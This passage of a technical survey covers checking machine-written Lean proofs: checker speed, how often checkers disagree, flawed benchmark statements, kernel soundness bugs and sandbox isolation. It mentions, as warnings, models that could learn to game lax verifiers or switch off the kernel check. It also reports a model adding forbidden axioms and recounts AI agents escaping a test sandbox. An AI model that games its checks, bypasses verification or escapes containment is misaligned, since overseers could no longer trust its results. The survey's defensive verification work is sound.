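Yes-or-no questions are a special case, because there are only two possible answers. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs of open problems. One of its problems, number 125 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions, concerns sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which means roughly that they always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N once N is large. The theorem has this form, with `S` for the set of sums:

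```lean
theorem target_theorem_0 : answer(default) ↔ 0 < S.lowerDensity := by sorry
```

Markers around `default` let the agent change that expression but not the rest of the statement. The agent replaced `default` with `False` and proved the equivalence, so the density is zero and the answer is no.

An editable truth value has the same weakness as the Riemann hypothesis example. An agent could set the value to the density statement itself, which would make the equivalence trivially true. A program can prevent this by accepting only the constants `True` and `False`.

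In OEIS Open, Adamczewski avoids the open value by having a model prove either the conjecture or its negation. This format is mathematically equivalent to filling in the value, since `True ↔ P` amounts to P and `False ↔ P` to ¬P, but it leaves no answer to inspect. The organiser can prepare two references and accept a submission that matches either one.

The Formal Conjectures collection made the same change. Its first benchmark release stated yes-or-no questions as `answer(sorry) ↔ P`, and the collection now states P directly. *Formal Conjectures* explains that the new form is simpler for tools such as Comparator and avoids mistakes with the scope of quantifiers. The old form placed the hole inside the theorem's type, where it had no name that a configuration file could list.

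A small example shows the mistake with quantifiers. Suppose someone formalises "Is every natural number even?" as follows:

```lean
theorem all_even (n : ℕ) : answer(sorry) ↔ Even n := by sorry
```

The variable `n` comes before the colon, so the solver must give one truth value that is correct for every `n`. `True` is wrong for 1 and `False` is wrong for 0, so the problem has no solution, although the answer to "Is every natural number even?" is no. If the statement is instead `∀ n : ℕ, Even n`, a solver can prove its negation.

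The negation has to apply to the whole statement, including its variables and hypotheses. One counterexample is enough to refute "every n with property H has property C". If the organiser negates only the conclusion, solvers have to show that every n with property H lacks property C, which is a much stronger claim and often false. Universe levels can also leave both the statement and its negation unprovable, as in Olšák's thread. Adamczewski also mentions that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

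Accepting disproofs also helps find misstated problems. Moalla and colleagues report that their system found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture as stated in the Formal Conjectures collection. The conjecture was proved two decades ago, but the Lean version lacked a hypothesis. A system that could only submit proofs would have failed on that problem without revealing why.

The format works only for yes-or-no questions. In another project, Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a better convergence guarantee for an optimisation algorithm and left open its learning schedule, the rule that sets the size of each step. The agent found a new schedule and proved the faster rate. There was no statement to negate, and the reference could not include the schedule because finding it was part of the task. For such problems, the reference has to leave the answer blank, and a person has to look at what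 the prover fills in.

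## Faster checks, and how often checkers disagree

A prover in training produces proofs far too quickly for a person to read every filled-in answer or for Comparator to spend a minute on each proof. According to Xin and colleagues, a single step of reinforcement learning samples thousands of candidate proofs, which all reach the checker at once. In the thread about Comparator that Rute started, Jannis Limperg, one of the developers of AXLE, explained that the GPUs are idle while the checker works through a batch, which wastes a lot of money.

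Suppose a step produces 4,000 candidates and the organiser can run 100 checks at a time. The batch takes 40 seconds at one second per check, and more than 13 minutes at the 20 seconds that Böving measured for Comparator. Rute pointed out that only candidates that compile need the slow check. If one in ten compiles, the slow checks take 80 seconds, but this time rises as the model gets better at proving.

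Lean takes several seconds to load Mathlib, so a server that loads it once and keeps it in memory can save some of the time without weakening the check. Xin and colleagues compiled 5,000 proofs of competition problems with three methods. The median time was 5.14 seconds with a new Lean process for each proof and 0.75 seconds with Kimina Lean Server, which sends proofs to a pool of running Lean processes. AXLE took 1.05 seconds. It also keeps Mathlib loaded, but it runs each request in its own sandboxed process so that a malformed proof can't affect the verdict on the next one. All three methods returned the same verdict on every proof, but they only compiled the proofs and did not compare them against a reference. Doing that comparison in about a second requires leaving out part of the check.

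### Comparing the text

Comparing strings takes the least compute. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests models on three sets of algebra problems, from textbook exercises (FATE-M) through graduate problems (FATE-H) to questions beyond PhD qualifying exams (FATE-X). Eight models had up to 64 attempts at each of 350 problems, or about 179,000 proofs. Each proof must compile in the Lean REPL without errors or `sorry`. A string comparison then checks that the model copied the theorem and its definitions correctly. Checking the definitions matters because 38 of the 100 FATE-X problems need concepts that Mathlib lacks, with an average of 2.4 new definitions each.

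String matching takes almost no time, but it makes mistakes in both directions. It can reject a statement whose explicit term is identical to the reference:

```lean
theorem pos (n : ℕ) : 0 < n + 1 := by sorry      -- reference
theorem pos (n : Nat) : 0 < n + 1 := by omega    -- submission
```

`ℕ` is only Mathlib's notation for `Nat`, but a literal comparison would treat them as different. It would also reject a submission that writes `lemma` instead of `theorem` or breaks lines in different places, unless the program first normalises such differences.

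String matching can also accept a changed statement, because an instance or notation declared above the theorem can change its meaning without changing its text. An organiser can prevent this by requiring everything up to the theorem to match the reference file exactly, but then the model cannot put its own lemmas before the theorem, which FATE allows.

The experiment setup in *FATE* lists no axiom check either, so a proof that uses `native_decide` or a custom axiom could pass. A problem counts as solved if one of 64 attempts is accepted, so a single wrong acceptance can add a false solution. This hardly matters for the harder sets, because the eight models together recorded ten solutions on FATE-H and none on FATE-X, and a person could read all ten proofs. Reading all the proofs would take much longer on FATE-M, where the best model solved 62.7 per cent of the problems.

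### Seed-Prover's two levels

ByteDance's Seed-Prover team checks proofs at two levels, as Thomas Zhu described in Rute's thread on who uses Comparator. For benchmark results, the team applies what Zhu called a crude check. Lean must report no errors and no `sorry`, and the proof may use only the three standard axioms. This check does not cover the statement. The team adds the comparison up to definitional equality only for the final submission.

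This order saves time because the crude check removes most failed attempts before the type comparison runs. The team could read the few final proofs that the comparison wrongly rejected. In a training loop, nobody would notice such a rejection, and the model would receive no reward for a correct proof.

Zhu's description does not include a replay. The team therefore relies on the original Lean run having sent every declaration to the kernel.

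### Axiom's verify_proof

AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compiles a formal statement and a candidate against a copy of Mathlib that is already in memory. It rejects a candidate that omits a declaration from the formal statement, changes a declaration's kind or type, or changes the body of a complete definition. It also rejects `sorry`, axioms outside the standard three, and `unsafe` definitions. By default, AXLE replaces the candidate's imports with its own standard header, so a submission cannot import unchecked files.

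Axiom Math's *verify_proof* lets users choose how strictly it compares types. According to the current documentation, by default the kernel reduces both types before the tool compares them. The alternative is to compare them without reducing them, which is faster but "may very rarely reject valid proofs".

During reduction, the tool leaves definition holes folded in both files. In the problem that asks for a number `large` with `37 < large`, unfolding `large` would turn the reference into `37 < sorry` and the submission into `37 < 38`, which would not match.

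An optional setting also accepts disproofs of these problems. To disprove the example, a solver would have to show that no number works, so the required theorem is `∀ large : Nat, ¬ 37 < large`. (This one is false, since 38 works.)

`verify_proof` gets most of its speed from not replaying any declarations. It assumes that every declaration entered the environment by Lean's normal route, which includes the kernel, but code in a submission can bypass that route. Xin and colleagues give a test case, taken from lean4checker's own test suite, in which `verify_proof` accepts a proof of `False` that lean4checker rejects. They had not seen such a submission in real traffic. Axiom Math calls this a known limitation that it does not expect to address, and recommends additional tools, such as Comparator and SafeVerify, for untrusted code.

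Xin and colleagues say that the tool is meant for cooperating clients. It is doubtful whether a model in training counts as one. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the malicious class, and Xin and colleagues warn that a lax verifier would teach a model to game the reward. Their defence is that such cases are rare in practice. But training could make them more common, because it reinforces whatever passes the check.

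### Treating library theorems as axioms

Böving suggested a different shortcut when Rute asked whether the new official checker could avoid rechecking Mathlib. When the checker meets a theorem from a trusted library, it can hand the kernel the statement as an axiom and leave out the proof:

```lean
-- in Mathlib, with a full proof
theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := ...

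-- what the kernel receives
axiom Nat.exists_infinite_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The checker adds the Mathlib lemma's name to the list of permitted axioms for this run. The kernel normally needs only a lemma's statement to check a proof that cites it, so the verdict on the submission's own reasoning is the same. The checker can also skip the lemmas that Mathlib used to prove the cited one, unless the submission needs them elsewhere. Definitions such as `Nat.Prime` have to keep their bodies because the meaning of the statement depends on them. Lean's module system, a newer way of importing files, uses much the same approach.

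Rute thought the shortcut would be easy to set up and add little soundness risk, and expected many people to adopt it. The risk is small if someone has replayed this copy of Mathlib once, since the only further assumption is that the copy has not changed. That assumption is not safe by itself in Comparator, because the Solution's build can change the compiled Mathlib. A version of Comparator with the shortcut would have to take the library statements from a copy that the submission cannot alter, such as the read-only package cache that Lean Eval uses.

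Böving objected that the axiom trick would throw away nearly everything interesting about the tool. The kernel takes little of Comparator's time, but the trick would probably also save time on writing and parsing the export, which would be shorter without library proofs.

### Whether the official checker should have a fast mode

Limperg wanted the official checker to offer an option that trusts a given set of compiled Mathlib files and preferably keeps them in memory between proofs. He already had a private tool that did this. Rute supported the request for a different reason. He argued that without a fast tool that is as trustworthy as speed allows, developers will unknowingly train their models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. In his example, a model learns from feedback that a proof passed all its tactics but failed in the kernel, and then starts to turn the kernel check off,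 perhaps so rarely that nobody notices.

Böving could see ways to fit a fast mode into Comparator's architecture, but it felt wrong to him because he wanted an ultimate judge. He thought that if someone reports that a proof passed the official tool, the listener should not have to ask which mode they used. Limperg replied that clear documentation and a secure default would solve this problem. He could understand an objection to complexity, but said that leaving the fast mode out would move the complexity to an unofficial repository that duplicated part of the code.

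Niels Voss asked that any fast version have an entirely different name. Otherwise people would say that "the comparator" had checked a proof when only the "fast comparator" had, and a flaw in the fast tool would damage trust in the full one. Böving said this was one of his two points, the other being complexity.

Nobody in the thread argued against having fast checkers. Rute agreed that the slow check should be the default and should decide final benchmark results, complete proofs and any contract involving money. Participants disagreed about who should maintain the fast checker and what to call its verdict. Limperg's prediction came true, since AXLE is a company's separate product with its own comparison code.

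This has kept the meaning of a Comparator verdict clear, as Böving wanted, but it has not solved Rute's problem. Under its stated assumption, `verify_proof` does not cover models that get around the kernel, so developers who use it for training have to catch that behaviour another way.

### How long the checks take

Xin and colleagues ran `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator on the same 1,000 requests, drawn at random from AXLE's production traffic. Each request had a 600-second time limit, and the machine handled four at a time.

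| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Mean time | 9.2 s | 37 s | 151 s |
| Requests with a verdict | 100% | 99.9% | 93.8% |

By the median, `verify_proof` is about 10 times as fast as SafeVerify and 99 times as fast as Comparator. By the mean, it is 4 and 16 times as fast, because a few heavy proofs take a long time with any tool. The mean is more relevant to an organiser who pays for machines. The paper does not report the means, so they are calculated here from its totals, assuming that these add up the times of all requests. Only that reading agrees with the paper's throughput figures. The timings are for `verify_proof` with the face-value comparison, which is not the current default.

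SafeVerify probably spends much of its time loading Mathlib. A run compiles the reference, compiles the submission and then checks the pair, so Lean loads the library about three times. In the experiment with 5,000 proofs, a fresh process took about four seconds longer than a preloaded one. Three such delays would explain the whole median of 10 seconds. A version of SafeVerify that kept Mathlib in memory might therefore need only a few seconds and still replay the submission's own declarations, which would close the gap in `verify_proof`.

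Comparator's median is nearly five times the 20 seconds that Böving measured on a fast desktop. Xin and colleagues attribute the gap between the tools to replaying the environment, reloading imports and other safeguards. But the replay can hardly explain Comparator's median. Comparator rejected 880 of the 938 submissions on which it reached a verdict, and most of these probably never got to the replay, because Comparator first checks for build errors, different statements and forbidden axioms. These figures fit better with Böving's remark that building, exporting and parsing take the most time.

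Because most candidates fail, running `verify_proof` on all 1,000 requests and passing only the accepted ones, 58 or 59 in all, to Comparator would have taken much less time than running Comparator alone. Even if Comparator had taken the full 600 seconds on each of those, total checking time would have been about 12 hours instead of 42. `verify_proof` accepted every submission that Comparator accepted, so the combination would not have missed any of them. It would also have dealt with the problem of unchecked declarations, since no proof would count until Comparator had replayed it. The saving would be smaller for a model whose attempts mostly succeed.

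### Counting the disagreements

Three sets of results show how often two checks disagree on the same proofs. The first is the comparison by Xin and colleagues. For the second, Patel ran SafeVerify in December 2025 on proofs by coding agents that had compiled without `sorry`. For the third, Adamczewski rechecked OEIS Open submissions with Comparator.

| Proofs | Check A | Check B | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | No verdict from one check |
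|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AXLE requests | `verify_proof` | Comparator | 58 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| The same requests | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | 51 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 139 compiling proofs by Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain build | SafeVerify | 118 | 21 | Not applicable | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open | SafeVerify | Comparator | 142 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

A disagreement can mean that one check wrongly accepted a proof, that the other wrongly rejected it, or that one of them ran out of time or memory. Disagreement counts do not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies.

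All 62 missing verdicts in the first row are Comparator timeouts. At most one of these timeouts can have occurred on a proof that `verify_proof` accepted, because `verify_proof` accepted at most 59 of the 1,000 requests and Comparator accepted 58 of those.

SafeVerify's two resource failures on OEIS Open affected the score, and a solver with a correct proof of an open conjecture would want to know why it was rejected. Proofs that settle conjectures by large computations may be especially likely to hit resource limits, because the kernel has to repeat the calculation. A grader should therefore report timeouts separately from rejections and rerun the timed-out checks with a higher limit.

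The seven proofs in the second row that `verify_proof` accepted and SafeVerify rejected are false rejections, caused by SafeVerify mishandling the names of private helpers. Comparator accepted all seven. Xin and colleagues report 99.3 per cent agreement between `verify_proof` and SafeVerify, but in 941 of the 992 agreements both tools rejected the proof. SafeVerify rejected 12 per cent of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` and Comparator both accepted. This rate could be very different for another collection, because it depends on how many files declare private helpers.

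The comparison cannot detect a false rejection that all the tools share. In this comparison, all three tools checked statements syntactically, so they would all reject a valid proof in which an extra import had changed an instance, and this would appear in the table as agreement. Rerunning `verify_proof` with definitional equality would show how many of the 880 joint rejections were of this kind, but the paper does not report doing this.

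**Different rules about `native_decide`.** Patel's 21 rejected proofs belong mostly to none of these categories. He sampled 50 problems from each of six collections and gave them to Claude Code, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.5:

| Collection | Problems | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-M | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| FATE-H | 50 | 19 | 15 |
| FATE-X | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| FormalIMO | 50 | 14 | 12 |
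| miniF2F | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| PutnamBench | 50 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 139 | 118 |

Most of the failures came from `native_decide`. Some uses were harmless, such as a proof that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which the kernel could have computed itself. Others replaced the whole argument with a brute-force count. Patel had not told the models to avoid the tactic, and said he had never heard of it. SafeVerify correctly rejected these proofs under its own rules, but the theorems may well be true and the calculations correct. Someone who trusts the Lean compiler would count most of them as solved.

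More than half of the failures were on miniF2F, where 11 of the 45 compiled proofs did not pass. The agent would have scored 90 per cent on this sample if every compiled proof counted, and 68 per cent if only those that passed SafeVerify did. If Patel had ruled out `native_decide` in the prompt, the agent would probably have proved some of these problems another way, so neither figure measures its ability well.

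Patel's totals by model do not match this table. They list 234 compiled proofs for Opus 4.5, of which 203 passed, while the table has 139 and 118. He did not explain the difference, but the failure rates are similar, at 13 and 15 per cent. For GPT-5.1-Codex, 90 of 92 compiled proofs passed, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39 of 45. Sonnet sometimes introduced axioms although Patel had told it not to. If a proof used such an axiom to reach its goal, the plain build accepted an unproved theorem, which is a false acceptance in the full sense.

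**False acceptances.** Xin and colleagues found no request that passed `verify_proof` and failed Comparator. Only an accepted proof can be a false acceptance, so this evidence rests on 58 accepted proofs rather than all 938 agreements. Finding no errors in 58 cases is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 5 per cent. The requests came from users who presumably wanted correct proofs, so they are little evidence about a model that has trained for weeks against `verify_proof` itself.

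In Patel's thread, Oliver Dressler announced a collection of crafted test cases, some of which build on Eric Wieser's example of a false rejection, and a comparison of several verifiers on them. They accompany his checker, *LeanParanoia*, which works without a reference statement. It replays the proof with lean4checker's code and looks for suspicious features, such as custom axioms, `implemented_by` and altered constructors. It also searches the source for phrases such as `local instance`, which would catch Rute's redefined plus sign but also reject a legitimate local instance. Users can choose to skip verifying trusted libraries such as Mathlib. Without a reference, the tool cannot detect a submission that proves a weaker theorem in ordinary-looking code, and its README recommends a checker with a reference for critical proofs. A collection like Dressler's can show which tricks a tool catches,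 but the proportions of cases in it depend on which ones its author thought of.

The five OEIS Open proofs that only SafeVerify accepted are the most interesting disagreement, because the conjectures were open and the solutions counted towards a published score. Adamczewski reports that the Lean versions of these five conjectures had an "unusual defect", but the footnote that reports the recheck does not explain it. Removing the five proofs and counting the two that Comparator added lowered Opus 4.8's total from 147 to 144 of 492, or from 30 to 29 per cent.

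The defect must be something in the reference file that the two tools treat differently. An ordinary mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean would not produce this pattern, because both tools compare the submission with the same file and would accept a proof of the mistranslated statement. A definition that depends on `sorry` would fit, because SafeVerify lets the solver replace it and Comparator does not unless the configuration lists it. The five solvers could then have proved statements about definitions of their own choosing, and SafeVerify's verdicts would be correct by its rules but false acceptances in effect. This is a guess from the tools' documented rules. Adamczewski has published the accepted proofs and the verifier's output for each submission, so anyone with the matching Lean version can test it.

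## What a passing check still leaves to trust

SafeVerify and Comparator disagreed about five proofs in OEIS Open, which suggests that their reference statements are defective. Most such defects cause no disagreement, because every checker compares the submission with the same file. The Lean Language Reference lists what a user still has to trust after a successful Comparator run: the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator's plumbing, the sandbox, and the absence of human error and misleading presentation in the Challenge. Of these, the Challenge has by far the longest record of faults.

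### Defects in reference statements

About 70 per cent of the 4,833 warnings that Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected concern operations that Lean defines for every input but mathematicians do not. The largest groups are division by a number that might be 0 (1,518 warnings) and subtraction of natural numbers where Lean might return 0 in place of a negative result (796). A warning only means that the program could not rule out a problem. The team examined 55 warnings from the ProverBench collection by hand and found that 42 pointed to real problems.

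Half of the 398 machine-checked certificates come from ProverBench files that declare facts as axioms. With the usual list of permitted axioms, SafeVerify and Comparator both reject a proof that uses one of these declared axioms. The remaining certificates are more serious for these tools because they concern statements that are false or have contradictory hypotheses.

One example is problem `algebra_56552` in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems. In English, a sequence a₁, a₂, ... has the property that, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. This takes an idea: a_n counts the strings of n zeros and ones that do not consist of a shorter string repeated. The n rotations of such a string are all different, so the strings fall into groups of n. With its notation updated, the Lean version is:

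```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by sorry
```

Here `n` can be 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis `ha` therefore includes the claim 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it. A solver can replace `sorry` with this:

```lean
  intro n
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
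```

SafeVerify and Comparator should both accept this proof, because it does prove the reference statement. Repairing the statement requires adding `0 < n` to both the hypothesis `ha` and the conclusion. Adding it only to `ha` makes the theorem false, because the hypothesis then no longer constrains `a 0`, while the conclusion still covers `n = 0`, where `0 ∣ a 0` means that `a 0` is 0. Any sequence that satisfies the new hypothesis and has `a 0 = 1` is a counterexample.

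Other examples from the audit show how differently a defect can affect the task:

| Defect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part of the question | Several versions of miniF2F ask for the inequality in a 1983 olympiad problem but not for the cases of equality | Easier theorem |
| Missing condition | An early CombiBench problem about 997 points in the plane allowed all of them to coincide | False statement |
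| Wrong number system | FormalMath asks whether the numbers a² + 1 form a proper subset of the numbers b² − 4b + 5. Over the naturals, b² − 4b stops at zero, so the second set loses the number 2 | False statement |
| Contradictory hypotheses | An early CombiBench problem required that no number below N is a period of a word, but 0 is a period of every word | Trivial theorem |
| Error in the source | A ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the formula for the solutions of an equation | False statement |

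Some omissions do no harm. The ProofNet version of a linear algebra exercise omits the condition that the space has finite dimension. The Lean statement is still true, and more general, because with `Classical.choice` every subspace of a vector space has a complement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless call the condition essential. Omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, and it may stay true, while omitting part of the conclusion makes it weaker.

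Defects in reference statements can raise or lower a prover's score. After 20 unprovable statements were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 0 to 3 solutions and Kimina-Prover-8B from 0 to 2. Repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how much a typical benchmark score would change.

### Testing a reference

A quick way to test the reference statement is to try to refute it. The team's checkers try small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and look for a contradiction among the hypotheses. An AI prover can search much further, as when the system of Moalla and colleagues disproved a misstated Poincaré conjecture. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention Erdős problem 124, whose Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly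 short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the reference statement.

A failed attempt to refute the hypotheses is weak evidence that they are consistent. Constructing an object that satisfies all of them is more convincing. For the sequence above, this construction fails at `n = 0`.

Definitions need tests of their own. Rute suggested following the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that formalised a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. Its authors supplied theorems that work like unit tests and pin down each definition. For the property `IsPrime` from an earlier example, such tests could be:

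```lean
example : ¬ IsPrime 4 := ...
theorem isPrime_iff (n : ℕ) : IsPrime n ↔ Nat.Prime n := ...
```

The weakened definition `2 ≤ n` fails both tests. Testing a single value like 4 catches only some mistakes, but `isPrime_iff` determines the property completely. Rute noted that an AI system could write the proofs, since a person only has to read the statements of the tests. He also imagined a shared library of tests with a list of the Mathlib definitions that have passed.

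Two people can also formalise the same English problem independently and then try to prove that their versions agree. Comparing hypotheses and definitions one by one is more informative than comparing only the complete theorems, because any two true theorems are equivalent. If one version of `algebra_56552` includes 0 and the other does not, trying to prove the two hypotheses equivalent will reveal the case `n = 0`. The method does not help if both people make the same mistake.

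Language models can help with the reading, but they raise many false alarms. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87 per cent of the labelled errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 30 per cent of its reports were correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from the Formal Conjectures collection. The other 18 were generated automatically, and an expert, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, then compared each of them with the original.

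### References written after the proof

Böving warns about Challenges that a program extracts from an AI's project. For example, if the submission weakens `IsPrime` and the program copies the statement and its definitions from there, the weakened definition ends up in both files. The comparison then succeeds because both sides come from the submission, and only a human reader can notice the problem.

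For proofs that never had a Challenge, Rute thought the best one could do was extract a Challenge from the solution. Someone then has to read the extracted definitions skeptically.

The problem is growing with the number of machine-written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean formalisations. As Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, report, the catalogue of formalisations records its own review status as unchecked. It includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which has no zeros with real part above 7/8 if the result is correct. For that claim, anyone can write a reference without opening OpenAI's files:

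```lean
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0 := sorry
```

Even this line needs some thought, because the zeta function is undefined at s = 1 but Mathlib assigns it a value there. That value is about −0.98, and the statement would be false if it were 0.

For theorems that are easy to state, Rute's remedy for a rejected proof is also the safer procedure here. The independent restatement becomes the Challenge, and the submitted proof serves to prove it. Suppose an untrusted project defines its own `IsPrime` and proves a theorem `many_primes` about it:

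```lean
-- Challenge.lean, written from the English statement
import Mathlib
theorem primes_unbounded (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := sorry

-- Solution.lean
import Mathlib
import Project
theorem primes_unbounded (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  obtain ⟨p, hlt, hp⟩ := many_primes n
  exact ⟨p, hlt, (isPrime_iff p).mp hp⟩
```

The last two lines translate the project's theorem into Mathlib's terms, using the lemma `isPrime_iff`. An AI system may write this part, because Comparator checks it too. If the project had used the weakened definition, `isPrime_iff` would be false and the translation would fail. As with any trusted file, the Challenge must not import the project.

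The procedure takes a lot of work when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts, because whoever writes the Challenge has to define them and someone has to prove that the project's definitions agree with the new ones. For a long chain of definitions, reading an extracted Challenge and testing each definition may be more practical.

### Soundness bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers fixed an unusual number of these bugs in the summer of 2026. According to Lean (2026), version 4.32.1 of 22 July fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Exploiting the bug required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

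The next bug did affect Comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 confirm that a malicious proof could have exploited the bug through Comparator.

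Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Its release notes list twelve kernel changes and classify five as fixes for soundness bugs. Two of those bugs, Kumar's and one concerning universe levels, affected Comparator users. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, was the first version to fix them. According to the 4.34.0 release notes, all three require deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source.

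The release notes say in most cases whether a second kernel would have helped:

| Fault | Fixed in | Could a false proof pass Comparator with the official kernel alone? | Would nanoda have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | 4.32.1 | No | Not needed |
| Kumar's bug | 4.32.2 | Yes | Yes, unless the proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda |
| Handling of universe levels | 4.33.0 | Yes | Yes |
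| Cache in the test for definitional equality | 4.33.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Test of whether a term is a proposition | 4.33.1 | Probably | No, it accepted the bogus proof too |
| Memory fault in Lean's runtime | 4.33.1 | Probably, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | Yes |

The table supports using nanoda as a second kernel, but it also shows the limits of doing so. Kumar demonstrated that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two kernels at once. The nanoda bug he used has since been fixed, so users need current versions of both nanoda and Lean. Separately written programs can also contain the same mistake, as two did in the fifth row.

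A third kernel, lean4lean, would probably have helped there. It is written mostly in Lean, and Lean's developers believe it does not have that bug. This is somewhat surprising, because lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ code and, according to Lean's description, probably shares some of its bugs. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so unlike nanoda it offers no obvious protection against a memory fault in that runtime.

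The release notes don't report anyone using these bugs to get a false theorem past a benchmark or collect a reward. But AI systems helped find most of the bugs in the table, and similar systems write the proofs that Comparator checks, so it seems reasonable that the manual classes unreviewed AI proofs as malicious.

The fixes also make it riskier to pin an old Lean release, because doing so pins the old kernel too. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, official kernels from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 repeated the caching error when they replayed exported text. Axiom's hosted Comparator runs on Lean 4.21.0, which predates all of these fixes. An organiser can compile with the old release and check its export with a current external kernel, if that kernel can read the old export format.

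Stricter kernels can cause false rejections too. Since Lean 4.33.1, the kernel does not compute numerals larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. A proof that needs larger numerals may therefore pass on an older release and fail on a newer one.

### Faults around the kernel

The kernel relies on other software. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases included an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Bugs in that version could make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases. Kernels that do not use GMP would have caught such errors.

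Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean's substring function that let the editor in Lean 4.33.1 show blue check marks next to a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The company stresses that this was not a kernel bug, and Lean 4.34.0 fixes it. Comparator is a Lean program, so its users have reason to install runtime fixes as well as kernel fixes.

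Running SafeVerify as well as Comparator gives some protection against errors in lean4export, because SafeVerify reads the compiled files directly. The two tools still share the official kernel and much of their replay code.

There is more reason to distrust sandboxes than there was in 2025. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. The agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. Proof checking needs no internet access once Lean and Mathlib are installed, and *FrontierMath Erdős* gives neither of its containers network access. For further isolation, an organiser can build and export the submission on one machine and carry only the exported text to another for the comparison and the replay.

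These are the assumptions that remain after a passing check, including the one about the Mathlib cache:

| Assumption | Consequence if it is false | Available safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The reference expresses the intended problem | The proof establishes a different theorem, or the task is impossible | Attempts to disprove it, tests for each definition, independent restatement, an expert reader |
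| The reference does not come from the submission | The same mistake appears in both files, and the comparison succeeds | Write the statement independently and derive it from the submitted theorem |
| A solver's answer to an open definition is a real answer | The solver has only restated the question | Human review, or a fixed form for the answer |
| Lean's logic is consistent | Every statement has a proof | None within Lean, because every kernel implements the same rules |
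| At least one of the kernels in use is correct for this proof | A false theorem may pass | Current releases, nanoda, further independent kernels |
| Lean's runtime and arithmetic library work correctly | The official kernel may accept a wrong result | A kernel that uses neither |
| Comparator and lean4export work correctly | The tool compares the wrong statements or reports the wrong verdict | A second run with SafeVerify |
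| The sandbox and the operating system contain the build | The submission can alter the reference or the checker | A fresh machine without network access, and a separate one for the verdict |
| The compiled Mathlib matches the pinned source | Both files use an altered definition | Compile Mathlib from source and keep that copy read-only |
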